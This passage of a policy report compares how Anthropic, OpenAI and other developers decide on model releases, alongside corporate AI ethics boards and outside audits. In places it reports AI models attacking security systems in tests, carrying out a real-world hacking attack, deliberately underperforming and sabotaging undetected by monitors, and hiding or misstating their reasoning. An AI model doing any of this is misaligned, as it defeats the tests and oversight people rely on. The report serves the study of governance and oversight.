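The slow appointments are harder to defend. By October, only three of the five trustee seats were filled, and the trust had left its vacancy on the company's board open for five months. During the same period, Anthropic was drawing up the share structure that gave the founders their 50.1%. A body whose main job is to choose directors should have a replacement ready when one leaves. The trust may have been looking for unusually good candidates, and the company said in 2023 that finding the first trustees had taken a year.

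### Expertise in AI safety

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety, and its current membership supports this. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it intends the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four current trustees made their name in AI safety research, unlike Christiano, who had done so before he joined in 2023.

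Anthropic values a wider range of experience. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) argued that AI could have larger economic effects than any other modern technology, and that someone who had led a central bank through a financial crisis would help the company respond. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Daniela Amodei praised Stubbs for following evidence even when it contradicted the accepted view in his field.

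This defence is reasonable if the trust only has to pick good directors, because people without technical training can judge whether a candidate is honest, independent and willing to ask awkward questions. It is weaker now that the company sometimes needs the trustees' approval for a risk report, because they may have to decide whether a technical argument is sound. The directors they have chosen do not supply that expertise, since the board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell, who come from medicine and corporate finance. Adding one or two experienced safety researchers to the trust, or giving the trustees a small staff of their own, would help more than appointing another distinguished generalist.

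### A trustee who joined the company

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Dastin, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, 4 August 2026). As a trustee, he had helped choose the directors who oversee management, and his new job made him part of management.

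There is no public evidence that the prospect of a job affected anything he did as a trustee, and he was well qualified for the new post. The trust's designers also wanted it to be close to the company. But trustees are barred from owning shares so that they do not profit from pleasing Anthropic. A well-paid job could be worth as much to a trustee as a block of stock, and those still serving now know they might get one. A waiting period of a year or two between leaving the trust and joining the company would reduce the temptation while still letting trustees work closely with the company during their terms.

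## Who decides whether a model is released?

Trustees and outside directors rarely decide whether a particular model is released. At most developers, the chief executive or a few senior managers make that decision, following the company's safety framework.

To compare these rules, suppose a developer has promised customers a new model for 1 March. In February, tests suggest the model is close to the point at which the company would consider it a dangerous tool for cyberattacks. The safety team asks for 90 more days to test it and strengthen its safeguards, but the sales team wants to keep the release date.

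Sharma recommends a stress test in which a board, before approving a launch, asks its finance chief how a 90-day delay would affect computing bills, obligations to customers, cash and pay. If the delay would cause a financial crisis, the board's right to order one has little practical value.

### Anthropic's two decision-makers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, gives the final say to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. Internal experts draft a risk report, the company's written argument about whether the risk from its models is acceptable. Colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The two then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans to develop or deploy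 models. They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer would decide on the request for 90 days, and could refuse it without asking the board or the trust. The policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree. The officer's duties include approving deployment decisions, so the officer's refusal to approve a launch should be enough to stop it, but the officer works for the company that the chief executive runs.

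The trust might hear about the dispute before 1 March, because since April 2026 Anthropic has had to brief the trustees regularly on training, test results and safeguards. The trustees could object, but their real power is over the choice of directors, and using it would probably take longer than the few weeks left.

The safety team would have trouble complaining through official channels if executives read its objections and launched anyway, because the policy allows them to do so. Staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy, and the company must promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk.

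The policy also fits this case badly because its list of dangerous capabilities does not include cyberattacks. The list covers two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and the automation of research. Anthropic addresses cyberattacks in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Sharma, the company's prospectus describes a further process in which a specialist team analyses, before release, how useful each model would be to attackers. The company then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict access or keep it from general use, and the board's safety and risk committee helps oversee this work.

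Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, not for each launch. A model released between reports needs a separate public analysis only if the company judges it significantly more capable than the models it has already analysed. The safety team could therefore make its request when no report is due.

### When Anthropic's board and trust must approve

The board and the trust must both approve a risk report if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk analysis", the argument that a model adds relatively little danger because other developers' systems already pose similar risks.

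Suppose the safety team warns that the new model could help criminals break into hospital networks. The executives might reply that the safeguards will stop nearly all such attempts. That is a claim about the model's own risk, so they could approve the report themselves. Or they might reply that three rivals already sell models that are just as useful to criminals, so a delay would protect few hospitals. If they relied heavily on this argument, the report would need the consent of both the directors and the trustees.

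The rule requires an outside check where it is most useful, when a developer justifies a release by pointing to its rivals. Every developer can make that argument, and if all of them do, the danger can grow without anyone feeling responsible for it. In such cases, Anthropic must also explain its reasoning in a report that compares its models and safeguards with those of competitors, sets out the benefits of going ahead, and describes what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

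But the policy lets the Responsible Scaling Officer decide questions of interpretation, including whether the argument played a "major role", and the officer is one of the two people whose decision might need approval. An executive who wanted to avoid the board could write a report that emphasised safeguards and mentioned rivals only in passing. Sharma also asks who makes sure that the company has the approvals before it proceeds. This matters because the rule requires approval of a report, and models can launch between reports.

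Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The February 2026 rewrite dropped that unconditional promise. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace.

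The two remaining promises to delay are narrower and apply only to models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments of their own, it will delay until its safeguards match theirs. Neither promise would help the safety team in February. The executives could grant the 90 days, but the policy would not oblige them to.

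### OpenAI's advisers, executives and committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, fits the invented case better because cyberattack ability is one of the dangers the company tracks. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before the company deploys it. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development, even if the company has no plans to release it.

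OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's safety leaders, would hear the request for 90 days. According to OpenAI, it could recommend approving the launch, testing further or strengthening the protections. The recommendation goes to the chief executive or a delegate, who can reject it. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can halt the release.

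If the group recommended the full 90 days and Sam Altman refused, the committee could still impose them. The committee had requested two delays by May 2026. Anthropic's policy gives no outside body a comparable power in an ordinary case.

The framework does not define *sufficiently minimise*, so the committee must judge what is good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objected that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

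### Consent and intervention

If a launch needs a committee's consent, it can't go ahead until the committee approves it. Managers who want to launch on 1 March have to bring the committee evidence and leave time for questions. If the committee only has the power to intervene, the launch goes ahead by default, and the committee has to find out about any problem and act before that date.

Suppose a launch is planned for 1 March, and the safety team loses its argument on 20 February. If a committee learns of this the same day, it has nine days to read the test results, question both sides and decide. If it learns on the evening of 28 February, it has one night to decide whether to stop a launch it barely understands. If it learns on 2 March, it can still order the company to withdraw the model, but attackers may already have used it. Withdrawal accomplishes very little if the company has published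 the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

The managers who lose most from a delay often control when the oversight committee hears about a model. They can wait until the results are final without hiding anything. OpenAI's committee is partly protected against this. Its chair, Zico Kolter, has mentioned final reviews, which suggests that it normally sees models before release. If its contractual approval right means that a release requires its consent, the committee has much more power than the published framework implies.

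Requiring consent also has drawbacks. An overseer that must approve every launch may start to do so automatically, and directors who have signed off on a model have a reason to defend it later. Part-time trustees could also delay an urgent security fix. Requiring consent only for a particular kind of argument, as Anthropic does, avoids some of these problems, but only if someone other than management decides when the rule applies.

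### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers kept the decision inside management, at least in the frameworks they published in 2025. Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, a model that has reached one of the company's danger thresholds can become generally available only after a corporate governance body accepts a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model's safeguards are adequate. People outside the product team would consider the request for 90 days, but the councils that Google has named for this kind of work are internal.

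Microsoft staff send an assessment and a recommendation to the executives in charge of the company's AI governance programme, who make the final decision or delegate it. Under Microsoft's framework, the process is subject to internal audit and general board oversight, but a launch does not need approval from the auditors or the directors. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, senior decision-makers at the company make the judgement with advice from internal and outside researchers. xAI, now part of SpaceX, set numerical limits for some test results in August 2025 and planned to make particular staff responsible for particular risks.

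None of these four frameworks gave an independent body the right to approve or veto a release. A safety team that was overruled on a release at one of these companies could still appeal to the board, but it would have no special procedure for this. Developers revise these documents often, so the details may have changed.

The table sets out who holds which right. The last four rows follow the 2025 frameworks.

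| Developer | Recommends | Decides | Must approve in advance | Can veto or halt | Told afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary case | Internal experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody else | No special veto; the board has its general authority | Board and trust |
| Anthropic, relying heavily on rivals' risks | Internal experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust | Board or trust, by refusing approval | Neither; both take part |
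| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Possibly the Safety and Security Committee, under an unpublished contract | Safety and Security Committee | The committee, if nobody consulted it earlier |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the safety case | Internal governance body | The same internal body | No independent body | No independent body |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executives in charge of AI governance, or delegates | Nobody else | No special veto; the board has general oversight | No independent body |
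| Meta | Internal and outside researchers | Senior decision-makers | No independent body | No independent body | No independent body |
| xAI | Staff responsible for each risk | Management | No independent body | No independent body | No independent body |

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level. It had concluded this the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

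OpenAI was already recovering from the Hugging Face attack, which other unreleased models had carried out. It had then stopped some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August.

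On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed Astra's Critical rating, the first the company had given any model. OpenAI rates a model Critical if, without much human help, it can either find unknown security flaws of every level of severity in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found new flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. It also went from an ordinary user's access to full control of a hardened operating system.

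In the same announcement, OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient for release. In a set of tests that tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also set traps to see whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did.

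Other evidence supported delaying the release. Astra still complied with about one in twelve of the trick requests, although further safeguards outside the model might have caught some of them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. Given this evidence, reasonable people could have disagreed about whether to approve the release or ask for 90 more days.

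OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first public warning. None of the four announcements from 7 August to 3 September identifies who approved the release. The 1 September announcement says "we believe Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk", but "we" could mean the advisory group, Altman, a delegate or the committee. Because the announcements mention neither the advisory group's recommendation nor any action by the committee, it is unclear from them whether Kolter and the other committee members approved the launch, reviewed it without objecting or played no part.

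The committee at least had time to act. OpenAI had publicly announced the danger four weeks before the launch, so committee members could have asked for the evidence even if managers had told them nothing. They may well have asked, and they may have been partly responsible for the weeks of delay. If so, OpenAI left out the best available evidence that its oversight works as designed.

Naming the decision-maker would not help an attacker. Sharma proposes that whenever someone overrides a pause, the company should name that person and record the reasons before the release. For a Critical model, it would make sense to do this even without an override. A one-page record could list the advisory group's recommendation, any dissent, the executive who accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the date the committee received the evidence. OpenAI could publish most of this and give the rest to the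 attorneys general who supervise its foundation.

### Models that never leave the company

A company can also avoid the release procedure by keeping a model for internal use. Mills (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models internal, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Employees who knew what release would involve feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

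Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, but they are anonymous, and the article does not show what share of the staff agrees with them. Neither company disputed the main point in its reply. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

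The Hugging Face attack supports Anthropic's remark, since the models involved were unreleased. Internal models may also have fewer restrictions than public ones and more access to the company's own code. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false explanation to the people monitoring them. That weakens every procedure described above, because executives, committees and trustees all depend on tests whose results such a model might be able to distort.

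Anthropic's policy applies to some internal models, but mostly after their use has begun. A risk report must cover an internal model if the company determines that the model could pose risks of sabotage or automated research well beyond those of models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If the company makes this determination between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. For example, if staff started using a model on 1 March and the company made its determination on 20 March, the public might not see the analysis until 19 April, after seven weeks of use.

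The board and the trust would usually have no right to approve that use in advance. The company must explain in its next risk report how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. The report might not have to cover a model whose main danger was that an employee might misuse it for hacking, because the test for including internal models refers only to sabotage and automated research. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, the whole industry should prevent even a chief executive from getting around the rules on internal use, but it does not unconditionally promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations.

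OpenAI's rules on Critical models and the committee's remit also apply during development. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two controls added for Astra. The model had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it, and the company at first allowed only limited internal use.

Since August, an automated monitor has also been able to page OpenAI's safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This rule works like a requirement for consent, because the work stops if the teams are still uncertain. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered. By November the monitoring covered every internal use in which a model had access to tools,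 according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

The people who receive these alarms work for OpenAI, and some belong to the research teams whose projects they would have to stop. They are well placed to handle an emergency in the middle of the night, which no board committee could do. The decision whether to start training or using a dangerous model is made more slowly, so an independent body would have time to take part.

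In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. The company was still working on a framework to put this into practice. If the Safety and Security Committee had to accept that documentation before a run could continue, it would have a say months before anyone promised customers a launch date, when a 90-day delay would cost the company much less.

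## What have advisory boards and review panels achieved without control of the company?

Technology companies have also set up bodies of outside experts with no power to elect directors or approve model releases. Google, the police equipment maker Axon and Facebook's owner, Meta, have each tried one, and DeepMind, the London AI lab that Google bought in 2014, has tried two. Some of these bodies got companies to fix problems or drop a product, but in almost every case the company could ignore them or shut them down.

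### Five design choices

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, divide the design of such a body into five choices:

- Its responsibilities might include advising directors, reviewing model releases, assessing risks or hearing from whistleblowers.
- Its legal structure can be external, with a contract between the board and the company, or internal, with employees as members. Employees find information more easily, but management can disband their board and they have less protection if they object.
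- Its members need a fair route in and out. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee pick the first members and that the board pick later ones. Nobody should be able to remove members for the substance of their decisions.
- Its voting rules affect whether it can act at all. A board that can hold emergency meetings only when the company asks for them cannot respond properly to an emergency.
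- Its resources include money, information and outside experts. A company that pays directly can use the money as leverage, so a trust funded years in advance is safer.

An external board's decisions can bind the company by contract, but a company that ignores them is legally liable, at most, for breach of contract. Members can also publish their findings or resign, and employees or shareholders may then press the company on the issue. Schuett and colleagues see these boards as an extra "layer of defense" that mostly supports or duplicates other work. They warn that a company's own teams might become less careful if they rely on the board to catch mistakes.

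| Body | Task | Who chose members | Access | Money | Binding power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external council | Advise on AI ethics | Google | Never tested | No budget announced | None | Google closed it after nine days |
| DeepMind Health's review panel | Scrutinise the health business | A DeepMind co-founder | Almost everything except patient data | £50,000 a year | None | Ended when the business moved to Google |
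| DeepMind's ethics board | Control any artificial general intelligence | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Extensive on paper | No publicly known decisions |
| Axon's AI ethics board | Advise on police technology | Axon | Some products in development | Fees from Axon | None | Nine of 12 members resigned |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Review content moderation | A special committee at first | Largely what Meta supplies | $20 million a year in 2023 | Individual content decisions | Still operating |

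### Google's external council

Google announced its council on 26 March 2019. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) describes a group of eight outsiders who would advise the company on problems such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. They would meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions.

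The members of Google's council included AI researchers, a former diplomat and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Thousands of Google employees signed an open letter demanding James's removal over her views on transgender people and immigrants, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned and said the council was not the "right forum", Mobile World Live reported. Google closed the council on 4 April, apparently before it had met.

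The council never gave Google any advice, so its failure is mainly evidence about how its members were appointed. A separate selection committee might have foreseen the objections, or at least had time to hear them before the announcement.

### DeepMind Health's independent reviewers

DeepMind gave outsiders much more freedom to examine its health business, which it founded in February 2016. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman personally chose nine reviewers, none of whom had worked with him before. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) reported "almost unfettered access". Its members signed no non-disclosure agreements and could speak to the press whenever they liked. DeepMind required only that they publish an annual report.

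The reviewers worked unpaid, but they had £50,000 a year to hire staff and experts without DeepMind's approval. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind agreed to increase the budget.

Some of this money paid for a security firm to examine Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff to possible kidney injuries. The panel published the firm's findings in full, including a few minor flaws. It also hired lawyers to study how DeepMind had handled patient records from the Royal Free, a London hospital trust. The panel's first chair, Huppert, writes in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* that the lawyers concluded DeepMind had not broken the law. Huppert says the panel would have published their advice whatever they concluded.

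A year later, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) reported that DeepMind had dealt with the security concerns, published new hospital contracts and greatly expanded its work with patients and the public. But DeepMind made its frankest public admission in response to a regulator's ruling, not to the panel. In July 2017, the UK's Information Commissioner ruled that the Royal Free had broken data protection law by giving DeepMind patients' details. DeepMind said it had underestimated the rules on patient data and had been wrong to treat Streams mainly as a tool for clinicians.

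In their 2018 report, the reviewers also asked whether DeepMind Health's promises would survive a new chief executive or an order from Google's parent company, Alphabet, and urged the business to find ways to make them last. Five months later, *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the Streams team would join Google. Research Professional News reported that the move would end the panel. The reviewers had identified the weakness that ended their work but had no power to correct it. Huppert notes that neither Google Health nor DeepMind has used an equivalent approach since.

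### DeepMind's attempt to separate from Google

DeepMind's founders wanted lasting protection for the whole lab. According to 9to5Google, DeepMind and Google signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement the year before Google bought the lab. The agreement was meant to stop Google from taking control of the lab's intellectual property unilaterally, and it would give an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind created. The companies did not disclose the board's members, though all three founders were rumoured to be among them.

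Elon Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended an early safety meeting at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. OpenAI's founding later angered DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. According to *Book review*, a discussion of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, Hassabis had invited both men in good faith and they then used what they heard. Outsiders who know enough to advise an AI lab may also be potential competitors.

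DeepMind's founders spent years trying to get more independence from Google. They reportedly suggested a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were working on. Google refused, citing the money it had already put into the lab. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, under Demis Hassabis.

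DeepMind had already been a separate legal entity, but that gave it little independence because Alphabet owned it. Its founders were asking Alphabet to give up control it had already bought, whereas Anthropic gave its trust the right to elect directors while the company could still negotiate terms with its investors.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon makes Tasers and body cameras for police forces. It paid members of its AI ethics board $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each of the two official annual meetings they attended, according to Schuett and colleagues. The Policing Project, an outside group, supplied the board's staff.

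Axon's AI ethics board had some early success. According to the Policing Project's *Axon AI ethics Board*, Axon responded to the board's first report by agreeing in 2019 not to develop face matching for body cameras, given the state of the technology at the time. Members also said their advice had persuaded Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media.

In May 2022, after a year of study, Axon's advisory board voted 8 to 4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, which police would have used only where they might otherwise have fired a gun. On 2 June, shortly after a mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a far larger plan to station armed drones in schools and other public places, alongside cameras with live surveillance. The company had never asked the board to consider this use, and it announced the plan after members had pleaded with it to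 hold back.

Nine members resigned on 6 June, among them Miles Brundage, later the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they said they had accepted that Axon could reject their advice, but that it had now broken its commitment to consult them. The same day, Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) reported that Axon had paused the project. The digital rights group EFF (2022), whose surveillance litigation director had sat on the board, also credited the public outcry and described the plan as thwarted "for now".

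Axon's retreat from facial recognition lasted about six years. In December 2025 the company began testing it on body cameras in Edmonton, Canada, according to an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, called the trial "early-stage field research". Barry Friedman, a former chair of the ethics board, objected that there had been too little public debate and expert vetting. Axon may not have broken the 2019 agreement, which depended on the state of the technology. But most of the people who had secured that agreement were no longer there to judge whether the technology had become good enough.

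### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews how the company moderates content on Facebook and Instagram. Schuett and colleagues found in 2023 that it was the only ethics board that could make binding decisions in practice.

Meta pays for the board through a trust, whose trustees it appoints. Unlike Anthropic's trust, this trust elects none of the company's directors. It funds and manages a limited liability company, which hires the board's members under contract. Meta supplies the money several years in advance, so it cannot easily punish the board for a ruling it dislikes, though it could refuse to provide more when the money runs out.

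A special committee chose the first members. The board now selects candidates through its own membership committee, and the trustees appoint them. Members serve three-year terms, which they can renew twice. In 2023 the board had 22 part-time members, who reportedly earned six-figure salaries, and an annual budget of $20 million. The budget may have changed since then.

Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on individual pieces of content. For example, Meta left up an AI-generated video that falsely showed a local UK politician giving views on immigration. The board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* overturned that decision and called for the video's removal because it contained hate speech against refugees.

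However, the board can change how Meta treats millions of other posts only by making a policy recommendation, which Meta may reject. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). A response can be a refusal, so that number does not show how much Meta changed.

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counted more than 300 recommendations since January 2021 and found that Meta had implemented or made progress on 74% of them. The board requires proof from Meta before it counts a recommendation as implemented. Even so, the 74% includes work that Meta may never finish, and it counts minor and major changes equally.

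The share of the board's recommendations that Meta can be said to have acted on depends heavily on whether work in progress counts. In an appendix on the second half of 2025, Meta listed 30 recommendations about enforcing its rules. It had completed seven, was working on 13, classed nine as long-term and planned no further updates on the remaining one. Counting only completed work gives 23%, while adding work in progress gives 67%. These percentages are not a fair measure of the board's whole record, because the appendix covers only six months and probably leaves out recommendations completed earlier.

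In 2024, Meta adopted one of the board's recommendations, to label content that people had created or altered with AI. This affected far more people than a ruling on a single video could. But the board's work on AI mainly concerns what appears on Meta's platforms, and Meta's 2025 safety framework gave the board no say over whether the company releases an AI model.

Meta can also make large policy changes without the board's consent. In January 2025 it overhauled its content rules and moved away from professional fact-checking towards notes written by users. In April, board co-chair Paolo Carozza said there was no reason to think Meta had "soured on the board" and that the company was still sending it cases, InnovationAus reported.

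The board has since continued to criticise Meta publicly. In June 2026 it questioned whether the company gave users due process when it deactivated their accounts (MediaPost, *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, 2026). On 20 October the board's co-chairs issued a statement about Meta's handling of Brazil's elections and of an Instagram account for "No Kings", a protest movement against President Trump (Oversight Board, 2026). Meta blamed technical glitches, while critics suspected suppression (Combs, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, 2026).

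A formal recommendation made on 20 October would have been too slow to help before the US midterm elections two weeks later. In 2025, Meta allowed itself 60 days to respond to the board's recommendations. On that timetable, its response would have been due on 19 December.

### When publicity and resignation worked

Publishing findings worked best at DeepMind Health, where many of the problems were cheap to fix and the company had little reason to defend them. Patching minor security flaws, for example, made Streams better. A critical report was not enough to secure a guarantee of independence from Alphabet, because that would have restricted what Alphabet could do with a business it wanted to expand.

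Resignation had the clearest effect at Axon, where an 8 to 4 vote had failed to restrain the company. Nine people left together over a particular product and publicly explained why, but the plan was already drawing criticism, so it is impossible to say how much the resignations achieved on their own.

Acquisti left Google's council on his own, before there was any product decision to reverse. The employees' letter probably did more to end the council than his departure. As at OpenAI in 2023, the staff had more influence than the people appointed to provide oversight.

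Advisers who resign also lose their access. Axon replaced its board with a council that comments on a limited number of products, and the nine members who left could no longer warn the public about what the company was planning. A credible threat to resign might be more useful than a resignation, but outsiders would rarely hear about a threat that worked, so the public record probably understates how often private advice succeeds. According to Schuett and colleagues, for example, DeepMind's internal review committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting protein shapes.

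### Early warning or cheap credibility

The members who resigned from Axon's board still thought their earlier work had been worthwhile. They had learned what companies were considering as well as what they were already selling, so they could alert legislators before a product existed. The Science Media Centre reported that Hetan Shah, then head of the Royal Statistical Society, praised DeepMind Health's panel for its access, budget and freedom to speak, and urged other companies to copy it. Suleyman wanted reviewers who would "yell at us", which employees might hesitate to do.

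Eminent outsiders don't always understand the technology, however. Quartz reported that DeepMind's reviewers seemed unsure how the company used AI on health data, even though they had special access to its systems and staff. The reviewers were free to speak because they had signed no confidentiality agreements, but Huppert says this meant DeepMind could not tell them about some matters at Alphabet. Those matters may have included the reorganisation that ended the panel.

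Critics think companies use such panels to gain a good reputation with little effort. The privacy campaign group medConfidential accused DeepMind of using its reviewers' 2017 report to excuse its handling of patient records. Huppert rejects the charge of "ethics washing" in DeepMind's case but agrees that it fits many similar bodies. Companies value the credibility that panels give them. In a report for Meta, Turner calls the Oversight Board "an industry-leading model of independent oversight", although Meta can reject any of its policy recommendations.

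The critics are right that these bodies are cheap. DeepMind got a year of scrutiny from nine prominent people for less than £60,000. But the panel published flaws that DeepMind could otherwise have kept private, so the company took a risk in return for the credibility. Google's council had published nothing when the company closed it, and Google had promised only a summary of the council's discussions.

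A company that wants candid advice could sign a contract that requires it to consult its advisers before certain decisions and lets them publish their advice. Under such a contract, Axon would have had to ask its advisers about drones in schools before announcing them. Axon could still have rejected the advice, but legislators and the public could have read it before the company committed to the plan.

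## How does an outside audit of an AI developer work?

Auditors check a company's claims against evidence, whereas advisers give the company their opinion. People in AI use "audit" for at least four kinds of assessment, and a developer can do well on one while failing another.

### Four jobs that people call auditing

| Job | What outsiders examine | A conclusion it could support | What remains unknown |
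|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | The model's answers and actions | Three weeks of tests found no sign that this model can reliably help with new cyberattacks | What better testers, or another version of the model, would reveal |
| Reviewing a risk report | The company's written argument and some of its evidence | The evidence supports the company's view that the risk is low | Facts that the company left out |
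| Checking compliance | Records of decisions, compared with the company's safety framework | The company followed its own rules for this release | Whether the rules are strict enough |
| Inspecting security | Networks, staff permissions and buildings | Testers failed to reach the model's weights in a month of trying | What a better-equipped attacker could do |

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed whether the company had given adequate information and analysed it rigorously. For a pilot review in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

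A company with lax rules can pass a compliance check. Anthropic could fully comply with its Responsible Scaling Policy and still release a model that would be dangerous if hackers used it, because a separate document covers cyberattacks.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that much of the talk about auditing AI companies is premature. Companies do not yet make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an outsider could check, and there is no settled way to measure that risk. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with established accounting rules, but someone auditing AI risk often has to work out what the rules should be.

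### From scope to follow-up

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week project due to start in early December 2026. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will study how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developer wanted. The project is much narrower than a full audit, but it involves most of the same steps, and its terms are unusually public.

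The developer and the outside auditors first agree on what the auditors will examine and what result would be good enough. Brundage and colleagues note that no generally accepted criteria are detailed enough for this work. They want auditors to choose their own measures, write them down before seeing any results, and widen the inquiry if something worrying turns up. A developer can weaken an audit at this stage without hiding anything, by offering its best-behaved model for inspection.

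The contract then settles who does the work, who pays and what stays confidential. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI, which will supply computing power, devices and desks. Transluce can send only people OpenAI approves, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, but a company could also use it to keep out its toughest critics.

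Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, along with selected tests and safety documents. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

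Auditors gather evidence by running their own tests, repeating some of the company's, reading records and interviewing staff. If the company can see the auditors' tests, it can train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on these tests without consent. They also suggest planting marker data that would later reveal whether a model had been trained on it.

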